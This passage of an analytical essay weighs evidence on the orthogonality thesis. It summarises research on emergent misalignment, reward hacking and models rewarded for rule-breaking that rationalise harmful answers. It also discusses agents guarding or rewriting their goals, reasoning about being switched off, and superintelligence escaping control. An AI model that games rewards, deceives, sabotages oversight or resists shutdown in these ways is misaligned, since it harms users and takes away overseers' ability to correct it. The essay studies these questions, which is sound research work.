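Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to emergent misalignment, which was consistent only above 200 billion parameters, while EMERGE found no clear relationship with size. The two results may be compatible, because EMERGE's largest model has 70 billion parameters, and its models gave no misaligned answers to the eight original questions after training on insecure code. The large shifts in EMERGE came from other datasets, such as sycophancy, which also affect smaller models.

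*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also suggests that a model can learn most of the narrow skill without becoming misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, tested every few steps, had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40 with no significant change in its other behavior, which then deteriorated sharply. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. In the other two, it would have kept 75% and 87%. Betley and colleagues had been more doubtful about early stopping because their Qwen model kept improving at the task after the misalignment appeared. The later result covers more models, but a test of 240 prompts could still miss a small change in behavior.

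Misalignment may also be easier or harder to reverse than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, mainly because the answers in the two sets of data differed in length. When the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Rewarded cheating

Developers are unlikely to train a model on insecure code deliberately, but they may reward misconduct by accident. *Reward hacking* means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by writing a program that detects the tests and prints the expected answers. Domingues and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which reward hacking led to broader misalignment during the kind of reinforcement learning used for commercial models. According to the *Peer Review File*, however, OpenAI's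 researchers found that hacking on real programming tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether good training beforehand prevents the damage. They first taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, so any change in them must come from the training. Afterwards the models almost always chose the listed cheeses and the American company. Their scores on tests of scientific knowledge and instruction following dropped during the first stage of training, then recovered to nearly the original level. Learning an arbitrary preference therefore reduced the model's measured ability very little, but a preference for certain cheeses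 affects much less of a model's behaviour than a goal that governs everything it does.

The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, models earned reward for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% within 60 training steps. Models with the character training reached only 60% by then, but had caught up by 120 steps. In another experiment, rewards for cheating on programming tasks raised the original model's rate of cheating on new tasks from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat.

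The earlier training did change how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules did not apply. One called a shiv "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. In the other cases, it often treated the request as an ordinary problem. So the rules still affected the models' reasoning after they had stopped preventing harmful answers.

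These experiments are less informative about ability than EMERGE. Khursheed and colleagues report that models whose rules came with different justifications scored about equally on ability tests. That comparison shows whether the justification affected ability, but not how much the cheating reduced it. A cheating model's scores are also hard to interpret, because it can pass a test by gaming it, without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

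### Good conduct spreads unevenly too

Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that good conduct, like bad conduct, can sometimes spread from a narrow source. They trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the models had practised advising others rather than facing dilemmas themselves. Narrower training, on cases like those in the test, generalised less. It improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

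In another case, giving reasons did not help. Khursheed and colleagues taught some models the bare rules, told others that the rules came from their constitution, and gave a third group a justification based on American interests. All three groups learned to break the rules at similar rates. More generally, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

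How far good or bad conduct spreads depends on the training examples and on how closely the test resembles them. Training on insecure code had no consistent effect in ten of Schreiber and Goldstein's twelve models, and Saxena's models misbehaved mostly when a cue was present. The toy model suggests one reason good training may spread less visibly. If a model already behaves well on most subjects, good examples produce few errors for training to correct, so they hardly move the shared quantity $s$.

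### Harmful answers and lasting goals

EMERGE is good evidence that a model can come to behave much worse while losing little of its ability to answer set questions. A model with a bad goal would also have to pursue it, and harmful answers do not establish that any of these models has one. Betley and colleagues describe the harm as diffuse and not directed at a goal. In the *Peer Review File*, they say that they deliberately avoid claiming that the models have misaligned goals, partly because it made no important difference whether the models were told in a prompt that they would gain or lose points.

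A lasting goal should also persist when a prompt is reworded. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied methods that train a model to answer consistently across different samples or versions of a prompt. They expected this training to weaken unstable faults and strengthen stable ones. Emergent misalignment usually decreased (in about three quarters of runs with two of the methods), while sycophancy usually increased. This suggests that emergent misalignment is less stable than sycophancy. However, much of the decrease also occurred when the researchers fine-tuned models on the models' own answers without selecting for agreement, so instability may not be the main reason.

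The ability tests are limited too, because each item in EMERGE's three tests calls for one answer, whereas a long project requires a model to keep to its aim and recover from mistakes. We cannot tell from the misalignment rates whether the models could do this for a harmful aim. If each of ten steps had an independent 20% chance of serving a harmful aim, all ten would do so about once in ten million attempts. Real steps are not independent, because a model reads what it has already written, and one bad step may make the next more likely. The true figure could therefore be far higher, but nobody can work it out from separate answers.

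A better test would be to give the fine-tuned model and its control the same long task in a simulated setting, once for a harmless purpose and once for a harmful one. The goal-directedness measure that Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues applied to building block towers would suit this, since it compares what a model achieves with what its abilities allow. If the fine-tuned model used its full abilities only for the harmful purpose, across many different prompts, that would be much stronger evidence of a bad goal than even a large number of alarming replies.

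## What the evidence says about each version of the orthogonality thesis

There seems to be no published test of that kind on a general system with a lasting narrow goal. The case against such systems therefore rests on indirect evidence, mostly from the many systems that trained on narrow goals and never became general. Nate Showell makes this case in *The orthogonality question is an engineering question*. The argument has four steps:

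1. No system that developers trained on a narrow goal has become generally intelligent.
2. The narrow goal is the cause, because it gives too poor a training signal.
3. The question is what practicable training can achieve, so a result that would need unlimited compute doesn't count.
4. Developers therefore can't realistically create a general intelligence that has a narrow goal.

Showell is less sure of this than the outline suggests, calling each failure "usually weak" evidence and accepting that a narrow goal might be enough with an enormous amount of compute.

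### Testing the premises

The first step is clearly true of programs that play board games or predict protein shapes. It is less clearly true of language models, which Showell describes as poor at understanding images and acting in physical environments. Models' progress at operating computers shows that this description is out of date for images. Physical skill has lagged. The robot model π0.5, for example, at first failed to lift most of the objects it was asked for. Showell also criticizes language models' abilities as uneven, and they still are in Epoch AI's tests of real work.

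If "generally intelligent" means good at everything, the first step is true but proves little. Systems with many goals or with goals that users can change have also fallen short of that standard, so the shortfall can't be attributed to narrow goals in particular.

The second step is the weakest. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that narrow goals prevent general ability, and $F$ the observation that a certain system stayed narrow. The observation supports $H$ to the extent that this ratio is greater than 1:

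$$\frac{P(F\mid H)}{P(F\mid \text{not } H)}$$

Most of Showell's examples are like a chess engine, which encounters only board positions and so would stay narrow whether or not $H$ was true. The probability that it stays narrow is close to 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is also close to 1. A thousand chess engines add almost nothing, because $1^{1000}$ is still 1. An agent with one goal in a world as varied as ours would be much more informative. If it had an even chance of becoming general when $H$ is false, and almost none when $H$ is true, its failure to become general would double the odds in favour of $H$.

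Better-controlled experiments point to other causes. The Kinetix agents had one fixed goal, and they kept their old skills when their puzzles varied enough. How much general models forgot after narrow fine-tuning depended heavily on the training answers and the size of the updates. But none of these studies changed only the goal, so the second step remains unproved, though not refuted.

Showell moves from narrow goals to narrow training *signals*, and there is good evidence that narrow signals limit learning. Networks gained little from being larger when they learned from reward alone, and they did better at the same task when they also had to predict what would happen next. A robot arm learned far more from its failures when the training program relabelled them with goals the arm had reached. In both cases, though, developers enriched the signal without having to give the finished agent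 a broader goal.

The third step's focus on what is practicable is reasonable, but what is practicable changes. For example, Wang and colleagues' very deep networks reached goals that shallower ones could not. Few developers have tried very hard to build a generally capable agent with a narrow, fixed goal. Companies sell systems that follow instructions, so they have little commercial reason to spend their largest budgets on an agent that can't. The lack of successes is therefore weaker evidence.

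### The reply from possible designs

Defenders of the thesis reply on Arbital that it concerns which agents are possible. If one training method fails to produce a general agent with a narrow goal, another design might still work.

The defenders argue for this partly from the number of possible minds. If a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ descriptions, and a claim that no mind has some property must hold for every one. They admit that this argument is crude on its own, since it would equally support the existence of a highly intelligent mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5. A critic in the comments compares it to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers.

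A stronger argument is that researchers can write down formulas for agents that pursue any goal. In the simplest kind, the agent works out the consequences of every policy and chooses the one that scores highest on a function $U$, which can be replaced without changing anything else. The drawback is how much computation these agents need. In early 2017, the best designs for agents that could also reason about their own future versions took time that grew roughly as a double exponential of the size of the statements they considered. For a size of 10, that is already about $2^{2^{10}}$, or $10^{308}$, steps.

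These designs make the weak thesis very plausible, but they provide little evidence about what anyone could build. The defenders also make a more practical claim, which they call *value loadability*, that at least one feasible way of developing advanced agents lets developers choose the agent's goal. Trained systems provide evidence about this claim, some of it unfavourable. For example, the CoinRun agent's developers could not choose its goal just by choosing its reward. They also had to know which variation its training levels lacked.

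### Science as a means to paperclips

The defenders' second reply is that a paperclip maximiser could become capable without valuing knowledge for its own sake. A critic might object that it would never study electromagnetism and would fall behind agents that enjoy learning. But the critic is assuming that studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips, and an agent that understood this as well as the critic does would study it for that reason.

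The reply is sound for an agent that already plans well and cares about the distant future. How far ahead it has to look is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent makes one paperclip per step, but could stop to study for $k$ steps and then make two per step for ever. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the two plans are worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{2\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

so study is worthwhile only if $2\gamma^k>1$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the agent should study for at most 6 steps. With $\gamma=0.99$ the limit is 68 steps, and with $\gamma=0.999$ it is 692. Arbital's paperclip maximiser counts every hour of a paperclip's existence equally, so it would accept a very long education. An agent trained with a steep discount has no reason to.

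Evidence from trained agents only partly supports the reply. Claude helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. This is good evidence that a system can do original research in the service of a goal it was given, whether or not it is curious. But Claude learned to do research partly from text by people who often were curious, so its success doesn't show that an agent trained only to make paperclips would acquire the same skill.

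Other agents failed to recognize useful steps toward their goals. Robots selected for finishing near the exit of a deceptive maze rarely solved it, and language models that had to build a tower skimped on measuring the blocks. The second failure is a small example of the kind the critics have in mind, but a narrow goal can't have caused it because the models were trained toward many other goals.

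### General ability first, narrow goal afterwards

A developer could first train a general system on varied data and tasks, and then give it a narrow goal. If this worked, Showell could still be right that a narrow signal alone is too poor to produce general intelligence, but the conclusion that nobody can build a general intelligence with a narrow goal would be false.

The second stage could be an instruction. A developer might permanently fix the prompt at "make as many paperclips as possible", much as Liu and colleagues fixed the goal input of their robot arm after training. Fixing the prompt does not by itself remove any ability, but tendencies from earlier training can conflict with it. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, sometimes picked up a useless key on the way to the square it was told to reach. A language model with a paperclip prompt would probably work on paperclips but still tend to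 be brief, refuse some requests and keep many other habits, so it would have a narrow task but not a single final goal.

Fine-tuning changes a model more deeply, but several findings suggest that it could leave ability mostly intact. Reinforcement learning on one subject often raised scores in others. In EMERGE, training on bad answers changed behavior a great deal but lowered ability only slightly. Replay can protect old skills while a model learns something new.

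But these changes were all mild compared with giving a model a goal that governs everything it does. Models tended to forget more when their new answers were further from their old ones, and an agent that related every request to paperclips would answer very differently from before. Most of those measurements concern answers to one new task, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds when a model's answers change on every subject at once. Training might also produce a different goal from the intended one, as it did in CoinRun.

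An experiment could test the route if it avoided the problem that an agent with one goal may ignore an exam. The solution is to pay the agent in its own currency. The experimenters would fine-tune one copy of a general model to pursue simulated paperclips in many settings, and a control copy to pursue many goals in the same settings, with equal compute. Both would then attempt unfamiliar tasks. In half of these, each success would produce paperclips, and in the other half it would produce none. If the control succeeded 80% of the time, the results for the paperclip copy might be:

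| Success when it earns paperclips | Success when it earns none | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 20% | The goal took hold and the ability survived |
| 78% | 78% | The ability survived, but the goal doesn't govern the model's behaviour |
| 20% | 20% | The model lost the ability, or doesn't connect the tasks with paperclips |

A little retraining would help to interpret the last case, since a model that recovers at once had probably kept the ability.

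The first result would be strong evidence that the two-stage route works if it also held on long projects, despite contrary instructions, and when paperclips came from a machine the model had never seen. The route would look doubtful if ability kept falling as the model acquired the goal, even with replay and small updates, while the control copy kept its ability and larger models did no better. If no method could give the model the goal, the route would fail, but not because of a limit on intelligence.

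### Whether competition favours intelligence as a goal

Even if a developer succeeded, the goal might not last. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026), an essay by a writer known as lumpenspace, accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. But it disputes that an AI which reflects on itself and keeps improving would stay attached to a trivial goal from its training. Lumpenspace argues that when agents compete in rich environments, those whose goals promote intelligence, open options and better world models have a systematic advantage.

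The main reason is that keeping a fixed goal takes extra work. A paperclip maximiser has to keep its concept of a paperclip usable as its understanding of physics changes and resist improvements that would weaken its attachment to paperclips, while holding off rivals that don't have to do either. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* similarly argues that an AI that doesn't waste resources on paperclips will eventually displace those that do.

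Human history is the essay's other evidence. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley, and with enough intelligence that urge led them to map the radiation left over from the early universe. Lumpenspace concludes that drives become more general as intelligence grows, but admits that people have also spent a great deal of effort on food, sex and status.

Lumpenspace lists five findings that would count against the argument. Existing experiments bear on some of them:

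- **Models keep their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changes.** Brown and Young's maze agents kept old preferences through a second stage of training, but their world stayed the same. The CoinRun agent never learned its literal target at all.
- **Systems that modify themselves protect arbitrary goals.** The agents in the maze, robot and fine-tuning studies could not rewrite themselves, so they provide no evidence.
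- **Agents that pursue intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid targets.** Novelty search is the nearest comparison. It easily beat a search for the exit in an enclosed maze, but had no significant advantage once the outer walls were open.
- **Reflection leaves narrow goals undisturbed.** Khursheed and colleagues' models did argue their way around rules they had learned, but the researchers were rewarding them for harmful answers at the time, so reflection may not have caused the change.
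- **One agent takes lasting control before competition can change its goal.** Nobody can test this in advance.

A dominant agent with no rivals is the hardest case for the argument, as lumpenspace recognises, because it would face little selection. lumpenspace answers that keeping control would be a very hard problem, requiring the agent to repair itself, supervise its descendants and anticipate new threats. That is a reason for the agent to stay intelligent, but its final goal could still be to make paperclips.

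One reader doubted that selection favours intelligence, since ants are very successful and vast numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few clever ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants don't compete with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Other readers objected that the orthogonality thesis is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, not which goals competition would produce. A third objection was that discovering where a goal came from is no reason to give it up, since people who know that evolution gave them their love for their children go on loving them.

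The second objection is right about the weak thesis. The strong thesis is more vulnerable, because if keeping a goal put an agent at a disadvantage, that would be a difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. How much the disadvantage would matter depends on its size and on how long the competition lasts. In the comments on Arbital, Paul Christiano considers two projects whose productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two. A project that is 5% less productive on average still has about a 48% chance of coming out ahead. If the competition ran for 100 independent rounds and the results multiplied together, that chance would fall to about 30%, and after 1,000 rounds to about 5%. Selection can therefore turn a slight disadvantage into near-certain defeat, but only if nobody wins outright early on. No experiment has measured how large the disadvantage is.

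### Rewriting a goal to win trust

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a more specific way competition could change a goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser would gain 100 paperclips from Alice's help and promises her a reward that would leave it with 10 fewer. Once she has helped, giving her the reward would only lose it paperclips. Alice can foresee this, so she refuses to help, and the agent gains nothing. If the agent visibly rewrites its goal so that breaking the promise counts as a loss of 20 paperclips, it will prefer to keep the promise. Alice then helps, and the agent gains 90 paperclips overall.

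The agent adopted the new goal because doing so served the old one. This works only if others can see at least part of the agent's goal and the agent cares how they treat it. Miller and colleagues expect no such changes in an agent far more powerful than everything around it, and some changes in an agent with a few strong rivals. Where many equals struggle to survive, they expect goals to converge almost completely, leaving hardly anything of the paperclip goal.

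They use "strong" and "weak" differently from Arbital. Their strong thesis is that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in *every* environment, and their weak thesis is that this is possible in *some* environment. The trust argument counts against only the strong thesis. It is purely theoretical, and an agent with a good reputation, or one that could sign an enforceable contract, might win trust without changing its goal.

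### Values that shift without converging

In these arguments, a goal is separate from the rest of the agent. Jessica Taylor questions that separation in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, arguing that greater intelligence changes an agent's values but does not lead every agent to the same ones. She therefore rejects both the orthogonal view, in which goals are unaffected as an agent becomes more intelligent, and the "diagonal" view, in which all agents converge on the same goals.

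The argument that bears most directly on narrow goals is that learning more about the world can make a goal ambiguous. An agent might begin with the idea that a paperclip is a piece of bent wire that holds paper together, then learn that static electricity can also hold paper together, an example from a critic of the thesis on Arbital. The original goal may not settle whether a charged sheet counts as a paperclip, and the answer would change what the agent builds. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating an old goal into a new understanding of the world, and takes this as evidence against at least the strong thesis.

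Another of Taylor's arguments is that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. Suppose one agent thinks a flood has a 20% chance of destroying its store and counts the loss as 100. A second agent thinks the chance is 40% but counts the loss as 50. Both expect to lose 20, so both would pay the same for a flood wall:

$$0.2\times100=0.4\times50=20$$

We can't tell from their choice which part is belief and which is value. Taylor argues that if intelligence changes beliefs, we should doubt that it leaves values alone. But the two are hard to separate only where evidence can't settle the belief. In this example, after enough years of flood records, both agents would arrive at the same probability, and their different values would then show in what they paid.

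Trained systems give partial support, because how cleanly goals separate from knowledge depends a good deal on the design. A policy that learns directly from reward has no separate part that holds its goal, and the maze agents' preferences depended on their whole training history. However, a planner with a replaceable reward function keeps its goal separate from its knowledge, and Sen Sharma and colleagues found that a language model represented its next programming job separately from the code for it.

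Obliqueness allows for a capable agent with a narrow goal but suggests that the goal would change somewhat as the agent learned. Taylor guesses, very roughly, that values lie three degrees from the diagonal, which would mean nearly complete convergence, but concedes that it is unclear what the number measures.

A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* makes a cruder objection, rejecting the thesis because some goals don't fit into a simple world model. Some goals are indeed too complicated for a simple mind, but Bostrom already allowed for this with the words "more or less". This limit doesn't prevent an intelligent mind from having a simple goal.

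### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that both premises of the usual argument that AI threatens human survival are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Here "intelligence" has to mean *general intelligence*, the full range of human abilities, which includes thinking about whether a goal is worth having. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, where it has to mean *instrumental intelligence*, or skill at achieving whatever goal one has. Müller and Cannon doubt that the orthogonality thesis holds for general intelligence.

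Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a chess program, which optimises its moves but has no information about the world beyond the board. In stories about dangerous AI, such a program realises that it can't win if somebody switches it off, which means it has considered a situation wider than the game. Müller and Cannon argue that if it can think "I cannot win if I am turned off", it should also be able to think "some things are more important than winning".

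Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an agent can consider a thought without accepting it. The only standard it has for judging another goal is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to switch to protecting ecosystems will therefore compare which choice leads to more paperclips, and will usually keep its goal.

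Häggström describes one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser gives up its goal because accepting will leave more paperclips than refusing, so all its reasoning is instrumental, including its reasoning about which goal to have.

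The reply succeeds if the agent evaluates everything by one explicit goal. Häggström grants that moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, leaves part of the question open. It is also uncertain whether trained systems work like the agent in the example. A language model's standard for judging goals comes from many sources, so reflection could change its conduct in ways that couldn't be predicted from any single goal.

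Khursheed and colleagues' character-trained models could discuss their rules and still break them. This is evidence against the hope, which a reader might draw from Müller and Cannon, that an agent able to think about ethics will act on its conclusions. But these were small models under pressure from rewards, so they are a poor guide to what a superintelligence would conclude.

### Values as a guide to what matters

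A final objection, from Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), is that an agent can't be intelligent at all without a rich set of values. A chess game with about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns has about $30^{60}$ possible sequences, or $4\times10^{88}$. No computer could examine them all, and the everyday world has far more possibilities. An agent must ignore nearly all of them, and Heylighen argues that its values determine what it ignores. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry without first having to learn that the berry is poisonous.

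Living things have many such filters, which often conflict and so keep one another in check. On this account, language models learn similar filters from human writing along with their knowledge. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would never propose using human bodies as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. An agent that pursued only one goal would lack these filters and remain confined to a small niche.

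The chess example counts against this conclusion. AlphaZero has one goal and examines only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, because it learned in training which positions are promising. An agent needs filters, but it can learn them while pursuing a single goal. Heylighen could fairly answer that filters for chess are useless elsewhere. The two-stage route would test whether an agent can learn broad filters first and then use them for one goal.

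Heylighen's claim about language models fits the evidence less well. If their values and their sense of relevance were inseparable, training that reversed the values should also have ruined the sense of relevance. Yet fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made its behavior much worse without greatly lowering its scores on standard benchmarks, and EMERGE found a similar pattern in several open models. Those open models also gave fewer coherent answers, which may mean they lost some of their sense of relevance too. So values and sense of relevance are linked, but much more loosely than Heylighen suggests.

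### The versions compared

The engineering version has two rows because the evidence differs between agents trained on a narrow objective from the start and agents that acquire general ability first.

| Version | What would count against it | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: some possible agent pursues any given tractable goal with high intelligence | A proof that high intelligence excludes some tractable goal | No such proof. Formal designs accept any goal but need impossible amounts of compute. Failed training runs don't bear on it. |
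| Strong: such an agent involves no difficulty beyond achieving the goal | A loss of efficiency, caused by keeping the goal, that persists as agents improve | No direct measurement. Changing concepts and long competition are reasons to expect some loss, of unknown size. |
| Engineering, narrow objective from the start | Single-goal agents stay narrow in rich, varied worlds where equally trained agents with many goals become general | Single-goal agents have stayed narrow, but mostly in narrow worlds. Reward alone is often a poor signal. No study has isolated the goal. |
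| Engineering, general ability first | Ability falls as the narrow goal takes hold, under every method, while controls keep theirs; or no method makes the goal take hold | Narrow fine-tuning can spare most abilities, and conduct can change a great deal at little cost in test scores. Nobody has shown a general system with one lasting goal. |
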